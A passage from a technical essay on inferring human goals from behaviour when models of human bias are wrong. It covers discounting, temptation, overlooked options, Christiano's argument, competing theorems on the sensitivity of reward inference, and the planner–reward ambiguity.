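If the person now asks for help choosing a door, the learner with the right model values the prize at 5, the average of its two candidate values, and recommends B. The learner with the wrong model is mistakenly certain of the prize's value and recommends A. If the prize is really worth 10, a person who follows that advice gets 9 less than they would from B.

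A more cautious learner might assume a lower β, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes for cases where biases are likely to distort judgement. With β = 0.1, one choice of A gives odds of only 1.8 to 1 that the person thinks the prize worthless, but after ten such choices the odds are about 390 to 1. A lower β slows the error but can't reverse it, because someone who thinks the prize worthless is always more likely to choose A than someone who values it.

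*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect in simulations. In one small grid, a short-sighted person heads for a modest reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and a Boltzmann learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more. The simulations also covered other biases, including optimism and loss aversion. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior, as it is with the two doors.

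The learner did not need an exact model of the bias, though. When it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, it often did much better than it did under the Boltzmann assumption. It outperformed that assumption even when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and steep discounting. Each simulated person had only one bias, unlike real people, who have several at once.

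### False beliefs and temptation

Wrong assumptions about a person's knowledge or self-control can mislead a learner as much as wrong assumptions about their foresight. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, and k sets how steeply the value falls.

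With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. The order reverses when both payments are 30 days further away, because $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23. So the person plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the smaller one on the thirtieth day. With a constant discount rate γ, the preference would never switch.

In the main example, Alice walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 and is four steps away, the café meal is worth 10 and is six steps away, and Alice divides each value by one plus the number of steps. At the start, the doughnut counts as 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal as 10/7 = 1.4, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts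 as 6 and the meal, still two steps away, as 10/3 = 3.3. Alice does not foresee that she will change her mind. Beth, who has similar preferences but does foresee it, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Alice's route makes little sense for someone who plans well. If she wanted a doughnut, there was a branch nearer her starting point, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A learner that models only random mistakes has to assume she made many of them. Evans and colleagues' learner instead explains the route by temptation. It infers that Alice values the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

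They then showed the learner three lunch choices by one person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their model, which included temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café. One walk doesn't show whether she was avoiding doughnuts or looking for noodles, so the learner keeps both possibilities.

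Nobody can look up the true preferences of an invented character, so the team compared the learner with human judges. They first showed 120 people evidence that the character liked the café. These judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this evidence. The three leading explanations were the same for this group and the learner, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation in both cases.

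For the three lunches, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, which includes an even split. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would reach the learner's conclusion, though the judges clearly did not just count the meals.

### Options the person never considered

People also pass over things because they never notice them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and overlooks a cheaper, fuller pack in a dull one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared them will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase isn't evidence of any of these preferences, because a shopper who saw only that pack would have bought it regardless of them.

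Freedman and colleagues asked which errors about a person's choice set, the options the person chooses from, do the most harm. They simulated demonstrators walking across four grids that contained lava. From each walk, the learner inferred how much the demonstrator minded lava and extra steps. They measured harm as regret, the return the learner lost compared with one that knew the true choice set. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

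| Did the person consider the best option? | Choice set that the learner assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real options missing, some false ones added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some real options missing, some false ones added | 2.06 |

The errors were mild when the person had considered the best option. The first two rows cancel exactly because, as Freedman and colleagues proved, swapping the true set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain if the person would pick the same option from either set.

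The severe errors came when the person had missed the best option and the learner was also wrong about which alternatives the person had considered. Regret then reached 24.7 in the worst case, but the median was zero, so a few very large errors account for the high average. In one case, the demonstrator had thought of only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. Among the routes the learner assumed the demonstrator had considered, that one was the longest and had the most lava. The learner therefore inferred that the demonstrator wanted long walks through lava, when the demonstrator actually wanted short routes that avoided it.

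Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because the chosen option is then less likely to be the worst on the list. This would not help with the peanuts, where the shopper noticed only the worse of the two packs. The main experiment also used random choice sets. In a separate test with a more natural bias, the demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, which left out one route on the learner's list. This omission produced a regret of 0.67, well above most of the averages in the table.

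### Accurate predictions from wrong values

In the two-door example, a developer cannot catch the learner's error by checking how well it predicts behaviour. Someone who thinks the prize is worthless picks A 73% of the time, and so does the short-sighted person who would love to have it. The full-foresight learner's false conclusion therefore predicts choices as well as the truth does, unless the situation changes. Once the prize is within two steps, a person who values it at 10 picks B more than 99.9% of the time, while the learner still predicts A.

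A poor fit to the behavior is sometimes a sign that the model of human limits is wrong. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice on the road. They gave a standard IRL learner the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones or parked cars. To explain the driving, the learner could add a bonus for ice and adjust the discount rate and the amount of noise. Even its best fit was poor. The original simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted one mostly crossed only the first and sometimes never reached the goal. Banerjee and colleagues picked this scenario to show that such failures can happen, so it does not indicate how often a poor fit would alert a developer.

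Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the warning will often be missing. Some of their examples concern what a person knows or remembers. A person walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes the person knew this infers that they like walking. Another person takes a drug that doesn't work, perhaps because they wrongly believe it does, because they picked up the wrong pill, or because they want its side effects. A third keeps forgetting passwords, and a learner with no model of memory may conclude that the person enjoys resetting them.

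Another simulation involved a writer with nine days to finish a tedious paper, for whom finishing early was slightly better. A perfectly rational writer would do the work on the first day or never, but this one left it until the last. After six days of waiting, a learner that allowed for random slips but not for procrastination inferred with high confidence that the paper mattered less to the writer than the effort. When the writer finished it, the learner attributed all nine days of behavior to noise, and its estimate of how much the paper mattered rose again to about where it had started. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never inferred with high confidence that the writer didn't care.

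Long-term plans make predictive accuracy an even weaker test of whether a model has identified a person's goals. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that attributes this behavior to a love of boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the real goal but makes two small errors about timing is right on 98%, so choosing the more accurate model selects the wrong one. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the chosen model will predict that the person ignores it. Company records make the problem worse, because they may show a student reading course notes online for months but not the exam the student was preparing for.

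One objection is that the fine details of behaviour would reveal the plan, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but doubt that it works reliably. They point to language modelling, where models built around the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

The last example is a smoker called Bob, who would keep smoking even if he could get a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the risks, or may believe that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many hypothetical ones. An assistant that acted on this theory would offer him cigarettes. People reject the theory because of what they know about addiction, which they did not learn by predicting Bob's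 behaviour more accurately.

### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a general argument of this kind in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. To set aside practical obstacles, he supposes that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that finding out what the person wants would still be an open problem, for these reasons:

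1. Many important tasks will require AI systems to make better decisions than human experts.
2. A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour leads to "human mimicry and no farther".
3. To do better, a system needs a model of people's mistakes, which determines what parts of their behaviour it should drop.
4. Writing down such a model is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.
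5. Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because it selects models for accuracy, and accuracy doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

AI systems plausibly need to outdo experts when designing a city or running a company, two of Christiano's examples. That need is less pressing if the systems help people without taking over their long-term decisions. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, contrasts learning what a person ultimately wants with learning the smaller goals the person is pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. People with good assistants that learn these smaller goals might form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, but they would still choose those goals with their own limited foresight. In the two-door example, an assistant that helped the person reach door A faster would be doing exactly what the person was trying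 to do.

A system trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them, so the claim about mimicry is too strong. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the claim for a system that imitates a group of experts exactly. Its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. But they also trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it almost always chose the move it assigned the highest probability. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, which removes blunders that only a few players would make. A model trained on players rated up to 1500, though, did not surpass them.

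A majority vote helps only with errors that people do not share. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote may fail, but the model can still do better if people write mostly about what they know. In the two-door example, short foresight is a shared error, and that remedy is not available. If a system is trained on a thousand people who each pick A 73% of the time and is set to take the most likely action, it will pick A every time.

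So a system can improve on people without an explicit model of their mistakes, but only because the vote acts as a crude model of those mistakes by counting anything rare as wrong. This supports Christiano's third premise more than it weakens it.

With unlimited data, the table in the two-door example would include cases where the prize is close and the person picks B, so the full-foresight learner could no longer conclude that the prize is worthless. It would still have to account for why the person pursues the prize when it is two steps away and ignores it when it is four steps away. Either the person wants it at both distances but doesn't see four steps ahead, or the person doesn't care about prizes that arrive late. Both explanations produce the same table, but an assistant should recommend the distant prize in the first case and leave the person alone in the second.

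Christiano's view of how hard it would be to model human mistakes is a judgement he doesn't prove, and the evidence on it is mixed. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a rough model of the right bias was often good enough, which is encouraging if you know which bias to look for. Christiano's deeper worry is that human decisions come from many interacting processes, so there may be no clear answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. Simulations can't test this, because the experimenter gives each simulated person a definite goal and then adds the bias.

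The smoker and the two doors support the last premise, since in those cases accuracy favours neither explanation or favours the wrong one. But information about mistakes could also come from other sources. Evans and colleagues' judges used their own understanding of temptation to interpret a few short walks. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that choices reflect a person's values better after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but they add that it is still difficult to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm. Researchers have also tried to infer both a person's goal and their limits from behaviour, which requires further assumptions.

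Christiano concedes that in a sufficiently narrow domain, such as driving from one point to another, people act almost rationally, and a simple model of their errors is close enough. The example of the two doors suggests that this works because a learner that assumes full foresight makes no mistake when the person can foresee every consequence.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this concession, up to a point. Assuming unlimited foresight lowered accuracy in predicting actions by about ten percentage points, even for crossing a road or overtaking. Yet their improved model inferred a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method, so in these tasks the wrong model of planning harmed the predictions more than the inferred goal. A planner deciding where to build a city's roads faces consequences decades away, and the same assumption could make a failure to foresee them look like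 indifference to the future.

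## How much error a slightly wrong model causes

No model of human behaviour will capture every limit on people's foresight, memory and self-control, so a developer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred goal. If it does, every improvement in the model brings the learner closer to what people want, but if it doesn't, an error too small to notice could ruin the result.

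Two groups of researchers have proved theorems about how errors in a model of human behavior affect the inferred reward function, and they drew opposite conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that inferred rewards get better as models of people get better. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. Both sets of theorems can hold because the two groups measure error differently and make different assumptions about what the learner already knows.

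### The optimistic bound and its exception

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behaviour model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from real behaviour. For each action a person takes, they divide its real probability by the probability the model gives it, then average the logarithms of these ratios. An exact model has a divergence of zero. They measure the error in the goal by the squared distance between the true and the inferred reward parameters, the numbers the learner needs to complete the reward function.

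Hong and colleagues begin with a worst-case result for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They prove that for any such task, any behaviour model and any set of recordings, some possible person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet leads the learner to an error more than half as large as the largest possible one.

Hong and colleagues give an example with actions from 0 to 1 and a single reward parameter. A parameter near 1 means the person wants high actions, and one near 0 means they want low ones. The learner sees one recorded action, at the very top of the range, and infers a parameter near 1. In fact the person wants low actions but greatly overrates a very narrow band of actions around the recorded one. The band can be so narrow that it hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, yet it produced the learner's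 only evidence. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person would have to overrate exactly the recorded actions and not the ones close to them.

Under a further assumption, they proved a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence is an average over the situations the person visits. The assumption of strong log-concavity concerns how behaviour responds to the reward parameters. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. For example, making chocolate even better won't cause someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla.

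The guest who chooses between tea and coffee meets this condition. Let θ be how much more tea is worth than coffee, and suppose it lies between 0 and 2. With β = 1, the smallest curvature c is about 0.105, so 2/c is about 19. Under the model, a guest with θ = 2 picks tea 88% of the time. If the guest really picks it 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.027, so the squared error is at most about 0.5. The learner infers θ = 1.39, which gives a squared error of 0.38.

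The guarantee weakens quickly as preferences get stronger. If θ can be as high as 10, then 2/c rises to about 44,000. Under the model, a guest with θ = 10 chooses coffee about once in 22,000 times. If that guest actually chooses it once in 1,000 times, the estimate of θ will be 6.9.

Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for particular biases. If a person discounts at rate γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

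2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

This bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount rate, but it can be very large even when the error is small. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 167. For comparison, a model whose probabilities are all within a factor of 2.7 of the correct values has a divergence of at most 1. A similar formula applies to people with false beliefs about what their actions will do.

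Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They do not settle how often real behaviour meets the condition, and rely on experiments to show that the bound is useful.

### Tests with one unknown number

In the first experiments, a simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner was given every reward except the goal's, which it had to infer within a range of 1 to 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray (an illusion of control), so they headed for the goal when the stopping point was safer. Others were short-sighted and favoured the stopping point. In all three grid layouts, small divergences came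 with small errors in the inferred value.

The team then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The only unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots who misjudged their engines, or who had not finished learning the game, produced the same pattern as in the grids.

Ten people also played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more of the human policy a model contained, the smaller the error in the pad's inferred position.

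This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The team made each improved model by mixing in the right answer, so every model moved straight towards it. A developer who revises a model of people by hand doesn't have the right answer, and may fix one bias while making another worse. The test also had only one unknown number, so the learner had few ways to go wrong.

### Measuring the distance between two goals

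Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors in a goal by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Multiplying every reward by 100 creates a large distance without changing what anyone should do. Two reward functions can also be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

They use a STARC metric instead, from a family that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, designed to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. The calculation has three steps:

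1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average, pick the smallest.
2. Rescale the result to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions, whose rescaled versions are at right angles to each other, are about 0.7 apart. For a single choice between two drinks, the first step just subtracts the average value:

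| True values of tea and coffee | Inferred values | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 200 and 0 | 198 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 12 and 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 0.02 and 0 | 0 and 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 |

The host still serves the right drink in the first two rows but the wrong one in the last, even though the Euclidean distance there is tiny.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance between the inferred reward function and the true one limits how much harm the inferred one can do. Suppose a system switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high as the old one. The loss in true return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. A large distance also guarantees that some switch of this kind does substantial harm. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, one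 STARC metric had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier metric.

Estimates of the distance between two reward functions can be poor when the environment is too large for exact calculation. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. Their estimates still ranked the reward functions they compared in the expected order.

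The drawback of dividing by the gap between the best and worst policies is that the metric then measures whether the learner has the person's preferences the right way round, without giving extra weight to strong ones. A guest who values tea at 0.02 more than coffee barely minds getting coffee, but the metric counts this as the worst possible mistake.

### The pessimistic results

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) began with a yes-or-no standard, which is whether a learner with unlimited data infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. If the learner only has to get the optimal policies right, the Boltzmann model still works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and is most likely to take the best one, whatever the exact probabilities. The short-sighted person at the two doors falls outside this group because their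 most likely choice is the worse door.

If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, which rescales the inferred rewards without changing the ranking. The model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors by either standard. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that if these were nearly right, the inferred ranking would be nearly right too, but they left the question for later work.

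Their 2024 paper tested that presumption by measuring distances between reward functions. It calls a behaviour model ε-robust to another way of behaving if a learner that assumes the model always ends up within a distance ε of the true reward function when people behave the other way. The learner must also stay within ε when the model is correct, and must never see behaviour that the model rules out. The guarantee fails if even one reward function leads to a larger error.

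**Slightly different behaviour.** A behaviour model is continuous if small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann model is one example. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous model is ε-robust to small changes in the observed behaviour, for any ε below 1. Under the Boltzmann model, a guest who picks tea 51% of the time values it 0.04 more than coffee. If the learner sees 49%, it infers the opposite preference, at a STARC distance of 1 from the true one. This can happen even when the model is right, because an estimate from a limited number of choices can easily be off by two percentage points.

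The people in such examples barely care which option they get. Excluding small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as you like without making the person care more about any choice.

**A slightly wrong discount rate** is hard to avoid, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The commuter from the earlier example can take the main road to the office, worth 4, or go through the park. The first row below uses the original rewards, and the second describes someone with far more extreme feelings about the park.

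| Reward for reaching the park, then for going on to the office | Park route at γ = 0.90 | Park route at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 5 | 5.5 | 5.55 |
| 181, then −195 | 5.5 | 3.55 |

If both commuters plan with γ = 0.90, they behave identically, so a learner must infer the same reward function for both. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.91. At that value, the original rewards favour the park and the extreme ones favour the main road, so the two reward functions are 1 apart, the largest possible distance. Whatever the learner infers must then be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

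Skalse and Abate proved that errors this large are possible in any environment where actions make a difference, however small the mismatch in discount rates. But a smaller mismatch requires more extreme rewards. With rates of 0.900 and 0.901, the rewards would have to be about ten times as extreme to reverse the commuter's ranking.

**A slightly wrong model of the world.** In another of their examples, a person walks on a grid with a slippery floor, and each attempt to step right is equally likely to move them right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for a straight step and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both reverse the signs for steps to the left, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. But a learner that thinks the floor isn't slippery considers only the straight steps,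 for which the two reward functions are exact opposites. A smaller error about the floor can have the same effect if the rewards for the different outcomes are further apart.

### Why the conclusions differ

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. These two points are closely linked. If a learner has to infer a separate reward for every move, potential shaping changes the rewards without changing the behaviour, so the logarithm of each action's probability stays flat in some directions. Strong log-concavity requires it to curve in every direction, so the optimistic bound can't apply to such a learner.

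Hong and colleagues' result can apply when the designer has already fixed the form of the reward function and left only a few numbers open. The learner in the grid experiment, for example, could consider goals worth between 1 and 4, but not that someone loves reaching a square and hates leaving it. This restriction excludes the reward functions that the pessimistic proofs depend on. Hong and colleagues also average over recordings, while Skalse and Abate's guarantee has to hold for every reward function, however strange.

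In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) acknowledge that a learner could fail their test and still come close to the truth for most reward functions. They add that limiting the candidates to plausible reward functions might remove the counterexamples, provided that the true one stays on the list. For instance, if only one kind of move earned any reward, a wrong discount rate could no longer change which policies are best. They also note that their early results assume unlimited data.

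Hong and colleagues admit that some environments magnify small errors in the reward parameters, so their bound doesn't limit how badly a system might perform in a new environment. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity doesn't hold could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

The optimistic result seems the better guide for a narrow task, where the designer knows what matters and only has to find out how much each thing matters. It offers little reassurance about a rich goal, such as what someone wants from a career or a city, because nobody can write down the right form of the reward function in advance. The pessimistic theorems show that an accurate behaviour model is not enough to guarantee success on such goals and that the learner also needs reliable knowledge of which goals are plausible, though they don't show that a learner will usually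 fail.

Later work has done little to settle this. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate repeat that mild errors about discount rates or the environment can be very harmful. Villin and colleagues (2026) bound the damage from a misspecified expert, but their bound concerns a wrong β, the one error that a Boltzmann learner could already tolerate.

### When a known bias helps

A person's bias can mislead a learner that models it wrongly, but Chan and colleagues found that when the learner models the bias correctly, biased people can reveal more about their goals than perfectly rational ones. This is because a rational person may do the same thing whatever they want. In one of their grids, a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist, who expects to avoid the hole, heads for the larger reward and so reveals which one it is.

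The effect also appeared in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. The learner was given the number of steps the driver planned ahead and had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, an uncertainty of 2 bits. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and their behaviour provided less than 0.01 bits of information about the reward function. Drivers who planned three steps ahead provided about 1 bit. When speed mattered enough to them, these drivers tried to overtake by driving off the road, which no driver who planned seven steps ahead did.

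Chan and colleagues compared eight kinds of bias, including random mistakes, with perfect rationality in small random environments. Every bias except loss aversion made behaviour more informative at some strength, but at many other strengths the biases made it less informative. The short-sighted person at the two doors, for instance, reveals nothing about the prize.

To benefit, the learner needs a precise model of the bias, which developers lack for real people. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that the learner would know the bias because the demonstrator had adopted it on purpose. All of their demonstrators were simulated, so we don't yet know whether people can plan three steps ahead on request.

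## Learning a person's limits and goals together

Developers lack a precise model of any real person's biases, but the system can instead infer the person's limits from the same behaviour it uses to infer the goal. Someone who ignores a prize four steps away but always takes it from two steps away seems to want the prize but not to look far ahead.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

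Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and the planner p is whatever turns R into a policy. The planner is a behaviour model that includes all of the person's skills, biases and cognitive limits, and the learner now has to infer it along with R. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

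They make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming it already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer can then predict the person perfectly and only has to split the policy into its two parts.

Consider the two doors again, this time without random slips. The person takes door A, worth 1, when the prize behind door B is four steps away, and takes door B when the prize is two steps away. All of these pairs produce that behaviour:

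| Planner | Reward function | Advice from an assistant that pursues this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option within two steps | 1 for door A, 10 for the prize | Take door B at either distance |
| Picks the worst option within two steps | −1 for door A, −10 for the prize | Take door A at either distance |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Carry on as before |
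| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Do the opposite each time |
| Follows a fixed list of actions, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Do anything at all |

Most people would choose the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the bottom three pairs degenerate, and anyone can construct them for any policy. The planner with the fixed list ignores its reward function, so replacing the zero reward with any other wouldn't change its behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

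An observer can reduce the usual ambiguity of IRL by watching the person in new environments. That doesn't help here, because all five pairs imply the same behavior in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how much loss this ignorance can cause. Whatever policy a machine follows, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest loss any policy could have. Suppose a host knows only that tea and coffee are each worth between −1 and 1 to a guest. Serving the wrong drink can cause a loss of as much as 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case average loss to 1, which is the lowest any rule can guarantee.

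They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Calling an action a mistake means saying that the person ought to have done something else, but the policy only describes what the person does.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the endless theories that fit their data. One might hope to use the same preference to explain a person's behavior, choosing "wants the prize but sees only two steps ahead" over a long list of actions.

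Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose the simplest pair that fits a person's policy takes a program of a million bits. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns this into a program for the policy, and a second instruction turns the policy into a fixed list with a reward of zero. If the two instructions take 200 bits, the fixed-list pair is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest pair. The other two degenerate pairs are just as easy to build, and reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row of the table, also takes only a few extra bits.

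The exact lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the right pair in one character. The argument applies to languages that, like ordinary ones, can express these simple operations briefly.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the fixed-list planner takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because every degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but it would probably allow other degenerate pairs whose complexity is split more evenly.

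But a pair can be almost the simplest and still be improbable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. If the pair that people find reasonable were also the simplest, this prior could strongly favour it over the fixed list. The argument therefore holds only if the reasonable pair is also well above the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

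They argue that judgements about rationality contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, a bias called anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this bias is for chocolate and for wine, and why the two differ. But this shows only that the reasonable pair of goals and limits is complex, and the person's behaviour is complex too. The shortest program for that behaviour might work by simulating something with goals and limits. If so, the fixed list would contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer.

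They also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple, explicit way to derive goals from behaviour. This is weak evidence against using simplicity as a guide. Physicists don't have a complete theory of nature either, and few would conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to finding one.

Their argument from disagreement is better. In studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people given the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risky choices, disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people agree about what someone did but disagree about whether it was a mistake, the verdict seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain. A pair that includes the verdict would then have to be longer than the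 policy. However, part of the disagreement may only show that people are poor judges of rationality.

The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. A program that looks for the smallest number is about as long as one that looks for the largest, so simplicity gives almost no reason to think that the person at the doors wants the prize, rather than wanting to avoid it and always choosing badly. An assistant that got this wrong would pursue the opposite of the person's goal. A learner therefore still needs some assumption beyond fit and simplicity, which is the paper's main conclusion.

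Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The weak assumption that people usually do better than chance by their own standards is enough to exclude the reversed pair. But other pairs that are nearly as bad remain, such as one whose planner follows a fixed list on weekdays and pursues a sensible goal at weekends.

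Someone who only wants to forecast behaviour can ignore all this. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that we can also ascribe preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them. To do that, an assistant needs the right pair of limits and goals.

Information from inside the person's head might help to identify the right pair. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob has been playing as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether the code estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the engineer would need to know what each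 variable stands for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how far a learner can get with fairly weak assumptions. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network plans as the person does, the learner can infer the person's reward function by adjusting the rewards until the network's policy matches the person's.

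Both of their methods assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption does not rule out the reversed pair, so each method adds another. The first method assumes that the learner knows what the person wanted in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. The second needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

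The demonstrators were all simulated. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move could go astray. Five of them had systematic biases:

- short foresight
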